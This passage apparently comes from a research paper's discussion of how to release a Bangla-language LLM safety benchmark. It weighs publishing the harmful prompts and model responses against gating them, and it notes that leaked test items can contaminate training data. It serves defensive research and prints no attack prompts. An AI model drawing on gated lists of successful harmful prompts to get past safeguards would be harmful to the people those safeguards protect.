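Most of this can be published without the harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues released labels and the code to repeat their analysis, and they provide the full prompts and responses on request. *BanglaShield* released everything, which makes the work easier to check but the harmful prompts easier to misuse. Public test items can also end up in a model's training data and inflate later results.

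The team can reasonably publish the documentation, code, benign twins and numbered results, and share the harmful prompts only with researchers who agree to conditions on storage and use. An institution should handle the requests, because individual authors change jobs. Harmful responses need stricter control than the prompts because they may contain usable instructions. Any list of which prompts worked also needs this stricter control. The team can also keep some test groups private for testing later models, provided outside bilingual readers have checked them.
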